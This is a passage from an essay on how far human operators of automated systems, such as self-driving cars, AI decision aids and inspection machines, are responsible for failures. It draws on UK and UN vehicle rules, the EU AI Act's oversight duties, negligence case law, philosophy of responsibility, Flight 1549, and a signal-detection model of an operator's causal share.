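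The wording also creates a problem for drivers who respond late but in time. The exception for expired requests removes the whole immunity, including the protection for people who have just taken over. If a driver takes over a speeding car in the ninth second of ten and is still slowing down in the eleventh, the Act, read literally, no longer protects her. She could then be prosecuted for speeding, which requires no proof of carelessness. Prosecutors might well leave such a case alone, but the Act does not require them to.

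A driver who ignores a request is not responsible for everything that follows. The car must be designed to deal safely with a person who fails to respond, for example by slowing to a stop. If it breaches the requirements by swerving into the next lane instead, she regains her immunity. The Act separates her failure to act from the car's failure to deal with it safely, a distinction many people would find difficult to make when judging an accident afterwards.

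She may also find it difficult to prove any of this. To rely on the immunity, she has to prove that she was the user-in-charge at the relevant time and that no valid request had expired. If she argues that the car mishandled her failure to respond, she needs only enough evidence to raise the point, and the prosecution must then disprove it beyond reasonable doubt. Most of the evidence will be in the car's records. Ministers can require companies to collect and share such data, but the recipients mentioned in the Act are public authorities and businesses such as insurers, not the person in the driving seat. Timing also matters, because drivers often begin to brake or steer a fraction of a second before the automation records that it has switched off.

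### Requests for people with different abilities

Under section 7(3) of the Act, ministers must impose design requirements aimed at ensuring that anyone who might legally be a user-in-charge can perceive the request, with particular regard to people with disabilities. A deaf person can hold a British driving licence, so a chime alone would not be enough. A flashing light might work, but not for someone looking at a book, and purely visual requests also produced slower takeovers in the experiments. A vibrating seat or a tug on the belt would reach more people.

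A driver with arthritis may hear the alarm at once but need longer to put down a tablet and grip the wheel. The Act's rule on the length of the period refers to the time that "the user-in-charge" needs and does not mention an average person. But the Act qualifies all these requirements with the phrase "so far as Secretary of State considers reasonably practicable".

The Department for Transport opened a call for evidence on 4 December 2025. It asked whether a request should vary with the user, whether there should be a stated minimum period, whether different situations need different procedures, and whether users-in-charge should have special training. As of late July 2026, Simmons & Simmons had found no formal government response.

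Varying the length of the request would match a person's duty to her capacity. If one driver needs six seconds and another needs twelve, a single ten-second rule gives the first more time than she needs and the second too little. But the length of the period also determines when the immunity ends, so a car that gave each user a different period would give each a different legal duty. The car would also need to identify the user and have some information about her health. A company would then be responsible for an estimate of her abilities as well as for the driving.

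A simpler solution is to set one warning period long enough for nearly everyone who may legally drive, with signals that use sound, light and touch. A longer period places greater demands on the sensors and the road. At 110 kilometres an hour, a car travels about 31 metres each second, so it must detect its limits some 300 metres ahead to give ten seconds of warning, and almost 460 metres ahead to give fifteen. If it cannot do so, it has to slow down or be able to deal with the hazard by itself.

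### The UN rules on takeover time

UN Regulation 157, which covers automated lane keeping, requires that drivers have at least ten seconds to respond to visible and audible warnings. If the driver does nothing, the car performs a "minimal risk manoeuvre" to bring itself to a safe stop. The Department for Transport calls ten seconds a de facto international benchmark. Under the illustrative estimates from the takeover experiments, ten seconds is enough for nearly all alert drivers but too short for about one in twelve of the hypothetical slower group.

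The regulation would also change how we see the motorway crash. The car could not have given ten seconds of warning, because it detected the lorry only 120 metres away. For imminent collisions, where such a warning is impossible, Regulation 157 requires the system to make an emergency manoeuvre, such as braking hard. When the car asked the woman to take over, it still had about twice the distance it needed to stop. It could have started braking before she had looked up, instead of using that time to hand over control.

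The newer UN Regulation 185, which the UN's vehicle forum adopted in June 2026, would cover automated driving much more broadly, in cars, buses and goods vehicles. According to UN News (2026), automated driving must be at least as good as a competent human driver's, and each vehicle must store safety-relevant data. This data could help a driver who has to prove when a request began.

The regulation uses the term "fallback user" for the person to whom a system may transfer control. GlobalAutoRegs (2026), a website that tracks vehicle rules, summarises a British proposal from April 2026 on vehicles that receive instructions from people directing traffic, for example to pull over or avoid a certain road. With one class of feature, the system may respond by handing control to the fallback user. Her role can therefore include ordinary driving tasks that the machine cannot manage, as well as emergencies.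 She resembles the British user-in-charge, but the UN text sets conditions for approving vehicles, so whether she commits an offence by failing to take over depends on national law.

The Department for Transport noted that the draft of Regulation 185, by contrast, had no minimum transition period and left manufacturers to justify the period they chose in a safety case, a structured argument that the vehicle is safe enough. This fits the rest of the regulation, which Japan's representative said relies more on safety management, safety cases and monitoring of vehicles in use than on fixed tests, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), an account of the negotiations.

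A manufacturer could use that freedom well by allowing twenty seconds for a planned motorway exit and braking automatically when there is no time for a person to help. But the periods could then differ between models, and a driver who hires an unfamiliar car may not know how long she has. A court would also have to decide whether the manufacturer's argument was sound, whereas it can check a ten-second rule against a log. Boeing also had a justification for its four seconds, so if Britain relies on safety cases, someone independent will have to test their assumptions about drivers before a driver's immunity depends on them.

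Regulation 185 was not yet in force in early December 2026, although UN News had expected it to take effect within about a month of the June vote. States have six months to object from 30 July, the date of the formal notice (United Nations, 2026). The regulation counts as adopted and enters into force unless more than a fifth of the contracting parties object, so the earliest it can take effect is around the end of January 2027.

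### Driver assistance

Many cars that seem to drive themselves belong to another legal category. UNECE's *UN Regulation No 171* (2024), in force since 22 September 2024, covers driver control assistance systems. These systems can steer, brake and accelerate, but the driver remains responsible throughout. She has to watch the road, and the car has to check that she is still engaged and warn her if she is not.

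If the woman on the motorway had such a system, her position would be much worse. She would have had no permission to read, so the four seconds between the alarm and the impact would do little to excuse her. A driver watching the road might have seen the lorry long before the sensors did. She would already have had a duty to watch the road before the alarm, and would have neglected it for as long as she was reading.

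The driver's duty to supervise requires sustained attention, which people are bad at maintaining for long periods. Monitoring the driver's attention can help, but it cannot establish whether someone who is facing the road has understood what is on it. The driver's duty also does not determine what the manufacturer owes. In *Benavides v. Tesla*, a jury assigned part of the responsibility to the company even though the driver was responsible for supervising the driver-assistance system.

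A driver also needs to know which category her car is in, and its marketing name may mislead her. Tesla has dropped the name FSD, short for "Full Self-Driving", in Europe and now calls the system "Tesla Assisted Driving" (Salisbury, 2026, *Tesla Assisted Driving the FSD rebrand aims to unlock Europe*). From 7 January 2027, British regulations will reserve terms such as "self-driving", "driverless" and "autonomous driving" for vehicles that the government has listed or authorised as able to drive themselves. Simmons & Simmons explain that the Act also makes it an offence to mislead users about what a car can do, even without using those terms. These rules give the seller some responsibility for the driver's understanding of her role. A driver misled by an advertisement would still have to watch the road, but the company that published it could be prosecuted.

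### Oversight duties in the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act covers AI used in a much wider range of work, including ranking job applicants, assessing creditworthiness and helping officials decide who receives benefits. It largely leaves cars to vehicle-approval law. For "high-risk" systems, it divides duties between the provider, who develops the system and puts it on the market, and the deployer, the organisation or professional who uses it. The Act does not give a comparable list of duties to an employee who oversees the system for the deployer. Her duties in that role come from her employer, her profession and other laws.

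Article 14 requires the provider to make it possible for people to oversee the system effectively while it is in use, with safeguards in proportion to its risks, autonomy and context. The provider must supply the system in a form that lets overseers, as far as is appropriate, understand its abilities and limits, notice malfunctions and interpret its output correctly. Overseers must also be able to disregard or reverse an output, stop the system, and remain aware of "automation bias", the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. For most uses of remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd, two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

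Article 26 requires the deployer to use the system according to the provider's instructions and to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The deployer must also monitor the system and suspend its use if it has reason to think that following the instructions could create a serious risk. If the factory inspector's machine were a high-risk AI system, her employer would clearly be in breach for not allowing her to halt the line.

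The two articles cover much of what Sterz and colleagues consider necessary for effective oversight. A stop button and the authority to use it give the overseer causal power, and training and clear output improve the overseer's knowledge. The articles do less to support self-control and intentions, which depend on how tired, busy or willing the overseer is.

The main objection to such rules is that an organisation can satisfy them by appointing someone who has no real ability to oversee anything. For example, a caseworker who reviews 300 automated benefit decisions in an eight-hour day has 96 seconds for each, including the time to open the file. She has completed the training and has both the authority and a button to overrule any decision. But being told about automation bias doesn't give her the time to resist it. If she approves a wrongful refusal, the record will show that a competent,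 authorised person checked it. The rule has then produced a moral crumple zone, in which she takes the blame for a failure she had little power to prevent. The organisation may also be worse overseen than before, because everyone believes that someone is checking.

Article 14 of the Act requires that people can oversee the system *effectively*, and a deployer that gives its reviewers 96 seconds has arguably failed to provide the "necessary support". On that reading, the caseworker's inability to oversee the system is evidence against her employer, whereas in a crumple zone she would take the blame. But neither article sets a maximum caseload, a minimum review time or a rate at which overseers should catch errors. To show a breach, an authority would have to establish what effective review required. It could do so by planting known errors among the cases and counting how many the reviewers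 found, and a careful deployer could run the same test first.

For other tasks, no training or staffing would be enough, because a person cannot check the output before it takes effect. If a provider cannot make effective oversight possible, Article 14 is a reason to redesign the system or keep it off the market.

Most of these duties were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them until no later than 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit, and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, has since entered into force, according to a headline that ERTICO, a transport-technology partnership, ran alongside its *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). If the final law kept the proposed deadlines, an employer who gives an overseer no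 authority today may be running a poor system without yet breaching Article 26.

### Weapons

Military policy uses more flexible language. The 2023 version of US Department of Defense Directive 3000.09 requires designs that allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use ...". US officials have explained that the appropriate level depends on the weapon and its use, so a person need not approve every strike. A commander might exercise judgement by deciding where, when and against what kinds of target to activate a system, even if nobody can stop a particular shot. In the UN talks on autonomous weapons in Geneva, negotiators have worked on a draft that refers to "context-appropriate human judgement and control". The word "control" is contentious because it suggests an ability to intervene, whereas judgement can be exercised entirely beforehand.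 The negotiators' mandate ran up to a review conference in November 2026, and their draft bound no state going into that meeting. "Appropriate" leaves room for the differences between, say, a ship's defences against missiles and a drone searching a town for targets. But it gives an operator much less guidance than a ten-second rule, and makes her conduct harder to judge afterwards.

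## What a reasonable operator would do

A court can check a ten-second limit against a car's records, but it has no such measure for "careful and competent" driving or "appropriate" judgement. It has to imagine a reasonable person in the operator's place and compare the operator with that person. The main dispute is over how closely the imagined person should resemble the real operator.

An objective standard requires the operator to do what a competent person would do, whatever the operator's own abilities, while a capacity-relative standard requires only what one could fairly expect of this particular operator. Suppose the driver with arthritis gets twelve seconds' warning and, despite her best efforts, needs fourteen. She fails the objective standard but meets the capacity-relative one.

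### A hayrick and a learner driver

English judges chose the objective standard in *Vaughan v. Menlove* (1837). Menlove had built a hayrick near the edge of his land, close to Vaughan's cottages. For five weeks people warned him that it might catch fire, and he once replied that "he would chance it". He made a chimney through the hay, which may have made matters worse. The rick heated up until it burst into flames and destroyed the cottages.

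Menlove's lawyer argued that the jury should have considered only whether he had acted honestly and to the best of his own judgement. Chief Justice Tindal replied that liability would then be "as variable as the length of the foot of each individual". He required the caution of a person of ordinary prudence, and thought juries able to recognise it. The case is a poor test of the difference between the standards, though, because Menlove might well have lost under either. He knew about the danger, and one of the judges suspected that he was counting on his insurance.

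Mrs Weston, the driver in *Nettleship v Weston* (1971), is more sympathetic. She was learning to drive with a friend, Mr Nettleship, who had checked her insurance before agreeing to teach her. She hit a lamp-post and he was injured. The Court of Appeal held her to the standard of a competent, experienced driver, which a learner cannot reliably meet. Lord Denning accepted that she was not morally at fault, but thought the risk should fall on her because she was insured. A later judgment, *Hinkson v Holder*, records that she was liable for only half of her instructor's damages.

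Lord Denning's reasoning shows the strength of an objective standard. A pedestrian hit by a learner driver is hurt just as badly as one hit by an expert, and had no say in who was driving. If the learner doesn't pay, the pedestrian bears the cost of the learner's inexperience. But this reasoning only concerns who should bear a loss, so it doesn't justify resenting or punishing the learner.

Incentives may justify a strict standard. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a tradition, associated with Moritz Schlick and J. J. C. Smart, that justifies praise and blame by their effect on future behaviour. On this view, a strict standard makes sense if it persuades people to practise more or to stay out of jobs they cannot do, but it is pointless for someone who can do neither. Critics object that a policy aimed only at good effects could justify blaming people who are known to be innocent.

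In *Nettleship*, Lord Justice Salmon wanted the standard to depend on who was complaining. He agreed that a learner owes other road users the skill of an experienced driver, but LawTeacher explains that he thought she did not normally owe it to her instructor, who knows she lacks that skill. The High Court of Australia once adopted a similar exception for people who supervise unskilled drivers, but abandoned it in 2008. The idea is still attractive for workplaces, because an employer who puts an untrained operator in charge of a machine is in a weaker position to complain about her mistakes than a customer she injures.

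### Children, disability and illness

The law relaxes the standard for some people. The American Law Institute summarises a 2016 case in which a four-year-old in Utah threw a rubber toy and blinded his babysitter in one eye. The state's supreme court ruled that children under five cannot be liable for negligence. For older children, courts commonly consider what one can expect of them at their age and stage of development.

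What is reasonable also depends on physical disability. Caldwell (2024) reports that most US states now compare a disabled person with a reasonable person who has the same disability. The *Restatement (3d) on Torts* (2010), an influential statement of American law, excuses a breach of a safety statute that was reasonable given the person's physical disability. On this approach, missing a chime does not make a deaf driver careless, but she might be careless if she chose a car that she knew had no other signal.

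Mental illness usually makes no difference to the standard of care. In *Dunnage v Randall* (2015), a man who did not know he had paranoid schizophrenia set himself on fire and burned his nephew. According to Clyde & Co's *Duty of Care* (2015), the English Court of Appeal held that a medical problem excuses a defendant only if it entirely eliminates responsibility, as sleepwalking does. Yet the same court had been more lenient to a lorry driver who crashed into a shop while affected by a tumour. According to e-lawresources' *Mansfield v Weetabix*, the court compared him with a competent driver who did not know he had such a condition, and found no breach. Pullar argues that this decision and the rule for children show that negligence law is really about fault. He proposes legislation that would let judges exclude some mentally ill defendants from liability.

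A practical reason to treat the cases differently is that a court can easily verify someone's age or deafness, while poor judgement is easy to claim and hard to measure. That reason is less persuasive for people who operate machines, because experimenters can measure how quickly a driver takes the wheel, and an employer can test how often an inspector spots a faulty part.

The standard can also depend on which side of a lawsuit the operator is on. Dorfman (2017), in *Negligence and Accommodation*, shows that courts generally hold defendants to a fixed level of care but take a claimant's abilities into account. The driver with arthritis probably could not use her slow hands as a defence if the injured lorry driver sued her, but they might help her case if she sued the manufacturer over her own injuries and the company argued that she had been careless.

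### "Ought" implies "can"

The capacity-relative standard rests on the principle that "ought" implies "can", often associated with Immanuel Kant. A person has a duty to do something only if they can do it. If the woman on the motorway could not brake within two seconds, she had no duty to do so, and it makes no sense to blame her for failing.

The principle does not settle the dispute, because "can" has more than one meaning. She was able to brake in general, since she did it every day, but perhaps not in those two seconds. Defenders of the objective standard can also accept the principle and move the duty to something within her power. A learner may be unable to drive well today, but she can stay off the motorway and buy insurance.

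Some philosophers deny that responsibility requires the ability to do otherwise. In an example by Harry Frankfurt (1969), recounted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Black wants Jones to perform a certain action and is ready to interfere with Jones's thinking if Jones hesitates. Jones does it for his own reasons, and Black never interferes. Jones could not have done otherwise, yet he seems responsible. Critics reply that Jones still had some alternative, because he could have shown a sign of hesitating.

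A similar case is a driver who hears the takeover request in good time but decides to finish the page she is reading, unaware that her brakes and steering have failed. It is hard to blame her for the collision, since she could not have prevented it, but she is to blame for not trying. Matthias's condition that a responsible person must have alternatives is therefore contested, and an investigator has to specify what the operator is supposed to be responsible for.

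Fischer and Ravizza (2012), in *Moral Responsibility for Actions*, focus on the process that produced an action rather than on whether the person had alternatives. A person has the right kind of control if the action comes from their own mechanism, such as ordinary deliberation, and that mechanism responds to reasons. The mechanism must be able to recognise reasons to act differently fairly regularly, but it only has to be such that it would act on a sufficient reason in at least one possible situation. They argue that someone who can act on one such reason can act on any.

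That last step is doubtful. Brink and Nelkin (2013), in *Fairness and the Architecture of Responsibility*, discuss an agoraphobe who would leave her home only if she were about to die there. Her ability to flee a fire does not show that she could go out for an ordinary reason. Similarly, an exhausted operator might sleep through a chime but jump up at an explosion. If she would respond only to the explosion, it is misleading to say she could have responded to the chime.

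Brink and Nelkin propose instead that blame is fair only if the person had a fair opportunity to avoid doing wrong. This requires both normative competence, the ability to recognise what one should do and act accordingly, and situational control. Outside circumstances can deprive even a competent person of situational control. Their main example is a threat of violence, but they also mention lighting too dim to see that another person needs help. A four-second warning seems to be the same kind of obstacle.

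Responsibility depends on having these abilities, not on using them. Otherwise nobody would be to blame for weakness of will, and the driver who had twelve seconds and spent them reading could excuse herself by saying she hadn't paid attention. Brink and Nelkin also consider whether competence and situation interact. If they do, ten seconds might be a fair opportunity for an experienced operator but not for a competent beginner, who needs longer to recognise the problem.

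Morse (2023), in *Criminal Responsibility Reconsidered*, does not see what Brink's idea of fair opportunity adds to its two components. Husak (2025), in *Is Fair Opportunity a Comprehensive Theory of Responsibility?*, objects that Brink's account neglects the importance of not knowing that an action is wrong. If two operators are equally capable of finding out that a shortcut is forbidden, and both take it, the one whose supervisor told her it was forbidden seems more to blame. In cases involving operators, I think the theory is mainly useful in practice, as a reason for investigators to examine the warning and the working conditions as well as the person.

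### Incapacity with a history

If an operator is too drunk to respond when the alarm sounds, the usual approach is to trace the incapacity back to an earlier choice, as with Hart's sea captain. Brink and Nelkin point to a similar rule in the Model Penal Code, an American model for criminal legislation, which denies people the excuse of duress if they were responsible for getting into that position.

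This is fair only if the operator had the capacity and opportunity to choose differently at the earlier time. She must also have been able to foresee the danger, and her choice must have contributed to the later failure. Drinking before a shift easily meets these conditions. The lorry driver with the tumour did not meet them because he didn't know he was ill, although he had been in two minor incidents earlier that day.

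Skipped training is harder to judge. Suppose an inspector misses a session on a new scanner and later fails to notice a fault. If the session did not cover that fault, she is to blame for missing the session but probably not for the resulting harm. If it did, we need to know why she was absent. She might have gone home early, or her manager might have scheduled the session during a shift when nobody could replace her.

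*Engineering a Safety Culture* (Reason, 1997) gives a real example of the second kind. A technician's faulty wiring of a signal box contributed significantly to the Clapham Junction rail disaster. He was hardworking but largely self-taught, and had picked up bad habits without adequate training or supervision. Reason therefore attributes the underlying problem to the system he worked in.

The motive for the earlier choice can matter too. In 1975 the co-pilot of a Boeing 747 approaching Nairobi misheard an instruction to descend to 7,500 feet and set the autopilot for 5,000, about 300 feet below the airfield. The crew came out of cloud a little over 200 feet above the ground, and the captain acted just in time. The co-pilot had been treating a tapeworm with unauthorised drugs that caused drowsiness. Reason considers this reprehensible, but less so than taking drugs for fun.

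### The substitution test

Employers need a way to decide such cases without a philosophical theory. Reason recommends the substitution test, which he credits to Neil Johnston. The investigator imagines replacing the operator with someone from the same field who has comparable qualifications and experience, and asks whether that person would probably have acted differently, given how events unfolded and how they looked to those involved at the time. If not, blaming the operator serves no purpose and may hide faults in the system. Reason also suggests asking the operator's peers whether they could be sure they would not have made a similar mistake.

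The test comes fairly late in a longer procedure:

1. Establish whether the person intended the action and its consequences. If they intended both, the case may be one of sabotage.
2. Check for alcohol or unauthorised drugs, and for any medical reason for taking them.
3. Find out whether the person knowingly broke a safety procedure, and whether that procedure was available, workable, intelligible and correct.
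4. Apply the substitution test.
5. If a substitute would probably have done better, look for deficiencies in training, selection or experience. If there are none, the error may be negligent.
6. If a substitute would probably have done the same, the error is blameless, though a history of similar errors may call for more training.

Reason estimates from experience that perhaps 90% or more of unsafe acts would turn out to be blameless. He contrasts the procedure with Lord Denning's ruling in a 1978 case that a single lapse can justify dismissal in some highly skilled jobs. Reason objects that all pilots make mistakes, so an airline that followed this principle would eventually have to sack every one of them.

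This procedure departs most clearly from *Nettleship* at the fifth step. A learner would fail a comparison with competent drivers, and the Clapham technician would fail one with properly trained colleagues. Reason's procedure then treats the lack of training as an excuse, whereas the Court of Appeal did not. The results are compatible because an employer deciding whether to discipline someone has a different purpose from a court deciding who should pay for a broken knee.

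Rough estimates from the takeover experiments suggest that about two thirds of drivers in the woman's position would have braked too late to miss the lorry, so she passes the test. Almost everyone would have braked in time with a twelve-second warning, so the driver who finished her page fails it. The result is less clear between these extremes. If 45% of competent operators would have made a mistake, a substitute would probably have avoided it, but hardly any of the operator's peers could be sure that they would have. Reason's two questions then have different answers. The second question seems fairer here, because a mistake that nearly half of competent people would make is poor evidence of carelessness.

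A more serious weakness is that the test compares people with their peers, who may all be doing the job badly. If all the reviewers in an office approve an automated decision after glancing at it for five seconds, each can say a colleague would have done the same. Reason's third step, which checks for broken rules, catches some of these cases. Vietnam Airlines uses a version that also checks whether the violation had become part of "local working practices". But a careless habit that breaks no written rule can pass every step.

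Courts do not have to accept common practice as reasonable. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), an American appeal court held tugboat owners liable for cargo lost in a storm because their tugs had no working radios to receive weather reports, even though most of the industry did without them. A similar approach suits the case of the office reviewers. It would be unfair to single out one reviewer for discipline, but the organisation that let the habit develop should still answer for the harm.

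### Knowing how it turned out

People who apply these standards nearly always know that something went wrong. Hindsight bias is the tendency to see an event as more predictable after learning that it happened. In *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante* (1995), Kamin and Rachlinski tested its effect on judgements of negligence. They asked some participants whether a city should pay for a precaution against flooding, and 24% said it should. Others considered parallel evidence at an imagined trial after a flood, and 57% found the city negligent for not taking the precaution. Instructions designed to reduce the bias made no significant difference.

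A flood is some evidence that floods are likely, so a small change of opinion would have been rational, but a change that more than doubles the share of people who would have required the precaution is hard to justify. The result also suggests that the substitution test needs to do more than refer to how events looked at the time. It would be safer to give assessors the operator's information without the outcome, mixed with records from days when nothing happened.

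### US Airways Flight 1549

In January 2009, an Airbus A320 hit a flock of Canada geese soon after leaving LaGuardia Airport and lost almost all thrust in both engines. Captain Chesley Sullenberger landed it on the Hudson River about three and a half minutes later, and all 155 people on board survived. To find out whether he could have reached a runway, investigators had pilots attempt it in a simulator in Toulouse, starting just before the loss of thrust. According to the NTSB's accident report, five of the first 20 runs were unusable because of poor data or malfunctions.

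| Attempted landing | Usable runs | Successful |
|---|---|---|
| LaGuardia runway 22, immediate turn | 6 | 2 |
| LaGuardia runway 13, immediate turn | 7 | 5 |
| Teterboro runway 19, immediate turn | 2 | 1 |
| All immediate turns | 15 | 8 |
| LaGuardia runway 13, after 35 seconds | 1 | 0 |

The pilots who turned immediately had been told what was going to happen, so, unlike Sullenberger, they did not have to work out what the birds had done to the engines or decide where to go. The 35-second delay allowed time for this. It does not look generous, because about a minute passed before Sullenberger told controllers that the plane might end up in the Hudson.

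One failed run is very little evidence, because a single trial would fail half the time even if half of all attempts after such a delay succeeded. But there is good reason to expect a delay to hurt, because the aircraft was heading away from LaGuardia without the power to regain height, and at about 185 knots an aircraft covers more than three kilometres in 35 seconds.

Even the successful runs do not show that turning back would have been reasonable. The pilots failed in seven of the 15 attempts despite knowing what was coming, and a failed attempt could have ended in a crash in a crowded city. The best result, five out of seven on runway 13, also depended on choosing the right runway. Sullenberger told investigators that turning back would have been an "irrevocable choice" because it would have ruled out the river. CBS News reported that he had no way of knowing whether he would make it.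 According to MPR News' *A final look at Flight 1549* (2010), Airbus accepted that a return was technically feasible but considered the Hudson the most appropriate choice. The NTSB concluded that ditching gave the best chance of survival.

A benchmark operator should have only the information available at each moment, need a realistic amount of time to understand it, and consider what happens if a plan fails. A model pilot who turns immediately is useful for finding out what the aircraft can do, but is the wrong standard for judging the captain.

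The rest of the flight shows that reasonable action can include errors and departures from procedure. Sullenberger thought he had kept a safe speed, but in the last 200 feet he was 15 to 19 knots below the lowest speed that gave a proper margin above a stall. The low speed, which the NTSB attributed partly to stress and workload, contributed to the hard landing. In 11 of 12 usable simulator runs, briefed pilots also descended onto the water more steeply than the target based on the aircraft's certification. Their angles ranged from 1.5 to 3.6 degrees and his was 3.4, so on that measure he did about as well as a substitute would have.

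The crew completed only about a third of the emergency checklist, which Airbus had designed for engine failures above 20,000 feet. Sullenberger started the auxiliary power unit, a small backup engine, long before it came up on the list. That kept the electrical supply going and preserved the system that protects the aircraft against stalling. A benchmark operator who followed the checklist in order would not have reached this step in time.

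The simulator runs don't show how long a competent crew needs to recognise such an emergency, or how late the crew could have turned and still reached a runway. Investigators could estimate the recognition time by surprising pilots with the failure during an ordinary training session, and the latest turning point by repeating the turn after delays of 5, 10 and 20 seconds. Similar surprise tests could also have shown Boeing whether its four-second assumption for the 737 MAX was realistic.

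## Measuring an operator's share in decisions made with a machine's advice

A factory inspector may judge hundreds of items a day with a machine's advice, and each judgement takes the same form. For repetitive work like this, researchers can calculate what an ideal operator would do and compare real operators with that standard. They can also calculate an operator's causal share, which is the part of the variation in outcomes that comes from the operator and not from the machine. A pilot, by contrast, might lose both engines once in a career, if ever, so investigators have to reconstruct what a reasonable pilot would have done.

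### Sensitivity and thresholds

The calculations use signal detection theory, a mathematical account of how to choose between two possibilities on uncertain evidence. Douer and Meyer (2019), in *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making*, apply it to a simplified inspection task. Each item is either intact or defective, and the inspector can judge only by its length. The lengths in each group follow a bell curve. Defective items are longer on average, but the curves overlap, so a fairly long item could belong to either group.

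The inspector's sensitivity, written d′ ("d prime"), is the distance between the two averages, measured in standard deviations. If d′ is zero, she can only guess. If she sets her cutoff halfway between the averages and rejects every longer item, she classifies 69% of items correctly when d′ is 1 and 87% when it is 2.3.

Moving an inspector's threshold for rejecting items makes one kind of mistake rarer and the other more common. If an inspector with a sensitivity (d′) of 1 lowers her threshold by one standard deviation, she catches 93% of the defects instead of 69%, but she also rejects 69% of the intact items instead of 31%. An employer who sees too many mistakes should therefore find out whether the problem is the inspector's sensitivity or her threshold. Better lighting might improve her sensitivity, but a badly placed threshold calls for clearer instructions about which mistakes matter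 most.

The best threshold depends on how common defects are and on the penalty for each mistake. In Douer and Meyer's task, 40% of items are defective. The inspector gains one point for each correct decision, loses one for rejecting an intact item and loses two for letting a defect through. Suppose *p* is the probability that an item is defective, given everything she knows. Rejecting it gains her an average of *p* − (1 − *p*), or 2*p* − 1, points. Accepting it gains her an average of (1 − *p*) − 2*p*, or 1 − 3*p*. Rejecting is better when 2*p* − 1 is greater than 1 − 3*p*, that is, when *p* is above 40%.

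The odds are therefore at the break-even point before the inspector looks at an item. A length halfway between the two averages is equally likely in either group and leaves the odds unchanged, so the midpoint is the right threshold when she works alone.

### How an alarm moves the threshold

Now suppose that a machine examines each item by a different method, and shows a red light for a suspected defect and a green light otherwise. Its d′ is 2.3, and its threshold is also at the midpoint. Out of 1,000 items, it produces roughly these results:

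| | Red light | Green light | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defective | 350 | 50 | 400 |
| Intact | 75 | 525 | 600 |
| Total | 425 | 575 | 1,000 |

A red light raises the probability of a defect from 40% to 82%, because 350 of the 425 red items are defective. A green light lowers it to 9%. The inspector should therefore reject an item after a red light unless it is short enough to bring the probability below 40%, and accept an item after a green light unless it is long enough to bring the probability above 40%. Her length threshold for rejecting items should be lower after a red light and higher after a green one.

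Working with odds gives the exact positions. The odds of a defect after she has seen the item equal the odds given by the light alone, multiplied by the likelihood ratio. This is how many times likelier the item's length is among defective items than among intact ones. For two bell curves of equal width, the likelihood ratio at a distance *x* above the midpoint is e^(d′*x*), where d′ is the inspector's own sensitivity. The break-even probability of 40% corresponds to odds of 2/3, so her threshold is the value of *x* for which

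odds from the light × e^(d′*x*) = 2/3,

which gives

*x* = (ln(2/3) − ln(odds from the light)) / d′.

After a red light the odds are 350 to 75, or about 4.7, and the threshold for an inspector with a d′ of 1 is about 1.9 below the midpoint. After a green light the odds are 50 to 525, and her threshold is about 1.9 above the midpoint. She should overrule a red light only for items shorter than about 93% of the intact ones, and a green light only for items longer than about 93% of the defective ones.

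An inspector with a d′ of 2.3 should move her threshold by only 0.85 in either direction. The formula divides by sensitivity, so a more sensitive inspector should give the same light less weight.

### From thresholds to a share

Douer and Meyer measure the operator's share using entropy, a measure of uncertainty from information theory, expressed in bits. The entropy *H* of a variable is the sum of −*p* log₂ *p* over all its values, where *p* is the probability of each value. A verdict that is equally likely to be "accept" or "reject" has an entropy of one bit. If 98% of verdicts are "reject", the entropy is about 0.14 bits, and if all verdicts are "reject", the entropy is zero.

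The share compares the uncertainty about the outcome before and after one learns the machine's output. With *Z* for the outcome and *Y* for the machine's output,

share = *H*(*Z*|*Y*) / *H*(*Z*).

The numerator is the average uncertainty about the outcome that remains once the machine's output is known. If the operator always follows the machine, no uncertainty remains and her share is zero. If the outcome is statistically independent of the output, all the uncertainty remains and her share is 100%.

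The ideal inspector with a d′ of 1 has thresholds 1.9 on either side of the midpoint, so she rejects 98.1% of items after a red light and 1.3% after a green one. The remaining uncertainty about her decision is 0.136 bits after a red light and 0.101 after a green one. Red lights make up 42.5% of the total, so the weighted average is 0.116 bits. She rejects about 42% of all items, so the entropy of her decision without knowing the light is 0.983 bits. Her share is 0.116 divided by 0.983, or about 12%.

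The ideal inspector departs from the machine's classification on only about 1.6 items in 100, so the 12% does not mean that she decides 12% of the items. Her departures also add little to her score. Someone who always followed the light would score about 70 points per 100 items, and she scores about 0.7 points more. Without the machine, she would score 26.

### What the model assumes and predicts

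The calculations assume an ideal operator who maximises her expected payoff and knows exactly how accurate both she and the machine are. She and the designers agree on how bad each mistake is. She and the machine observe different properties of the item, so their errors are independent given whether the item is defective. The basic model leaves out time pressure, learning and fatigue. It also assumes that the probabilities stay the same, so the share has to be recalculated whenever a software update changes the machine.

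Under these assumptions, Douer and Meyer prove that the operator's share rises with her own sensitivity and falls as the machine's increases. In their main example, a weapon classifies objects as targets or non-targets, and a person decides whether to fire. Her share is below 20% when the machine is more than twice as sensitive as she is, and close to zero when it is more than three times as sensitive. If the two are equally sensitive, her share is 60–80% when both are poor, because the machine's advice gives her little information, and 40–60% when both are good.

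If a classifier is far better than its operator at recognising targets, a rational operator will approve nearly everything it recommends, even when the law requires human approval for every strike.

The model also gives the operator the same share whether the weapon needs her approval to fire or fires unless she stops it, because it assumes that she makes a deliberate choice every time. As Baum and Laux emphasise, the two designs are very different if she has fallen asleep.

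### Testing the model on students

To test whether people behave like the ideal operator, Douer and Meyer recruited 60 students at Tel Aviv University, most of them engineers. The items were rectangles on a screen. The experimenters gave half the students a d′ of 1 and the other half a d′ of 2.3 by changing how much the lengths of the two groups of rectangles overlapped. Every student worked with two machines, one with a d′ of 1 and one with a d′ of 2.3. They completed 100 trials with each machine, the first 50 mainly for practice, and saw after every trial whether they had been right.

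| Inspector | Machine | Predicted share | Measured share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak (d′ = 1) | Weak (d′ = 1) | 69% | 77% |
| Weak | Strong (d′ = 2.3) | 12% | 46% |
| Strong (d′ = 2.3) | Weak | 87% | 85% |
| Strong | Strong | 47% | 60% |

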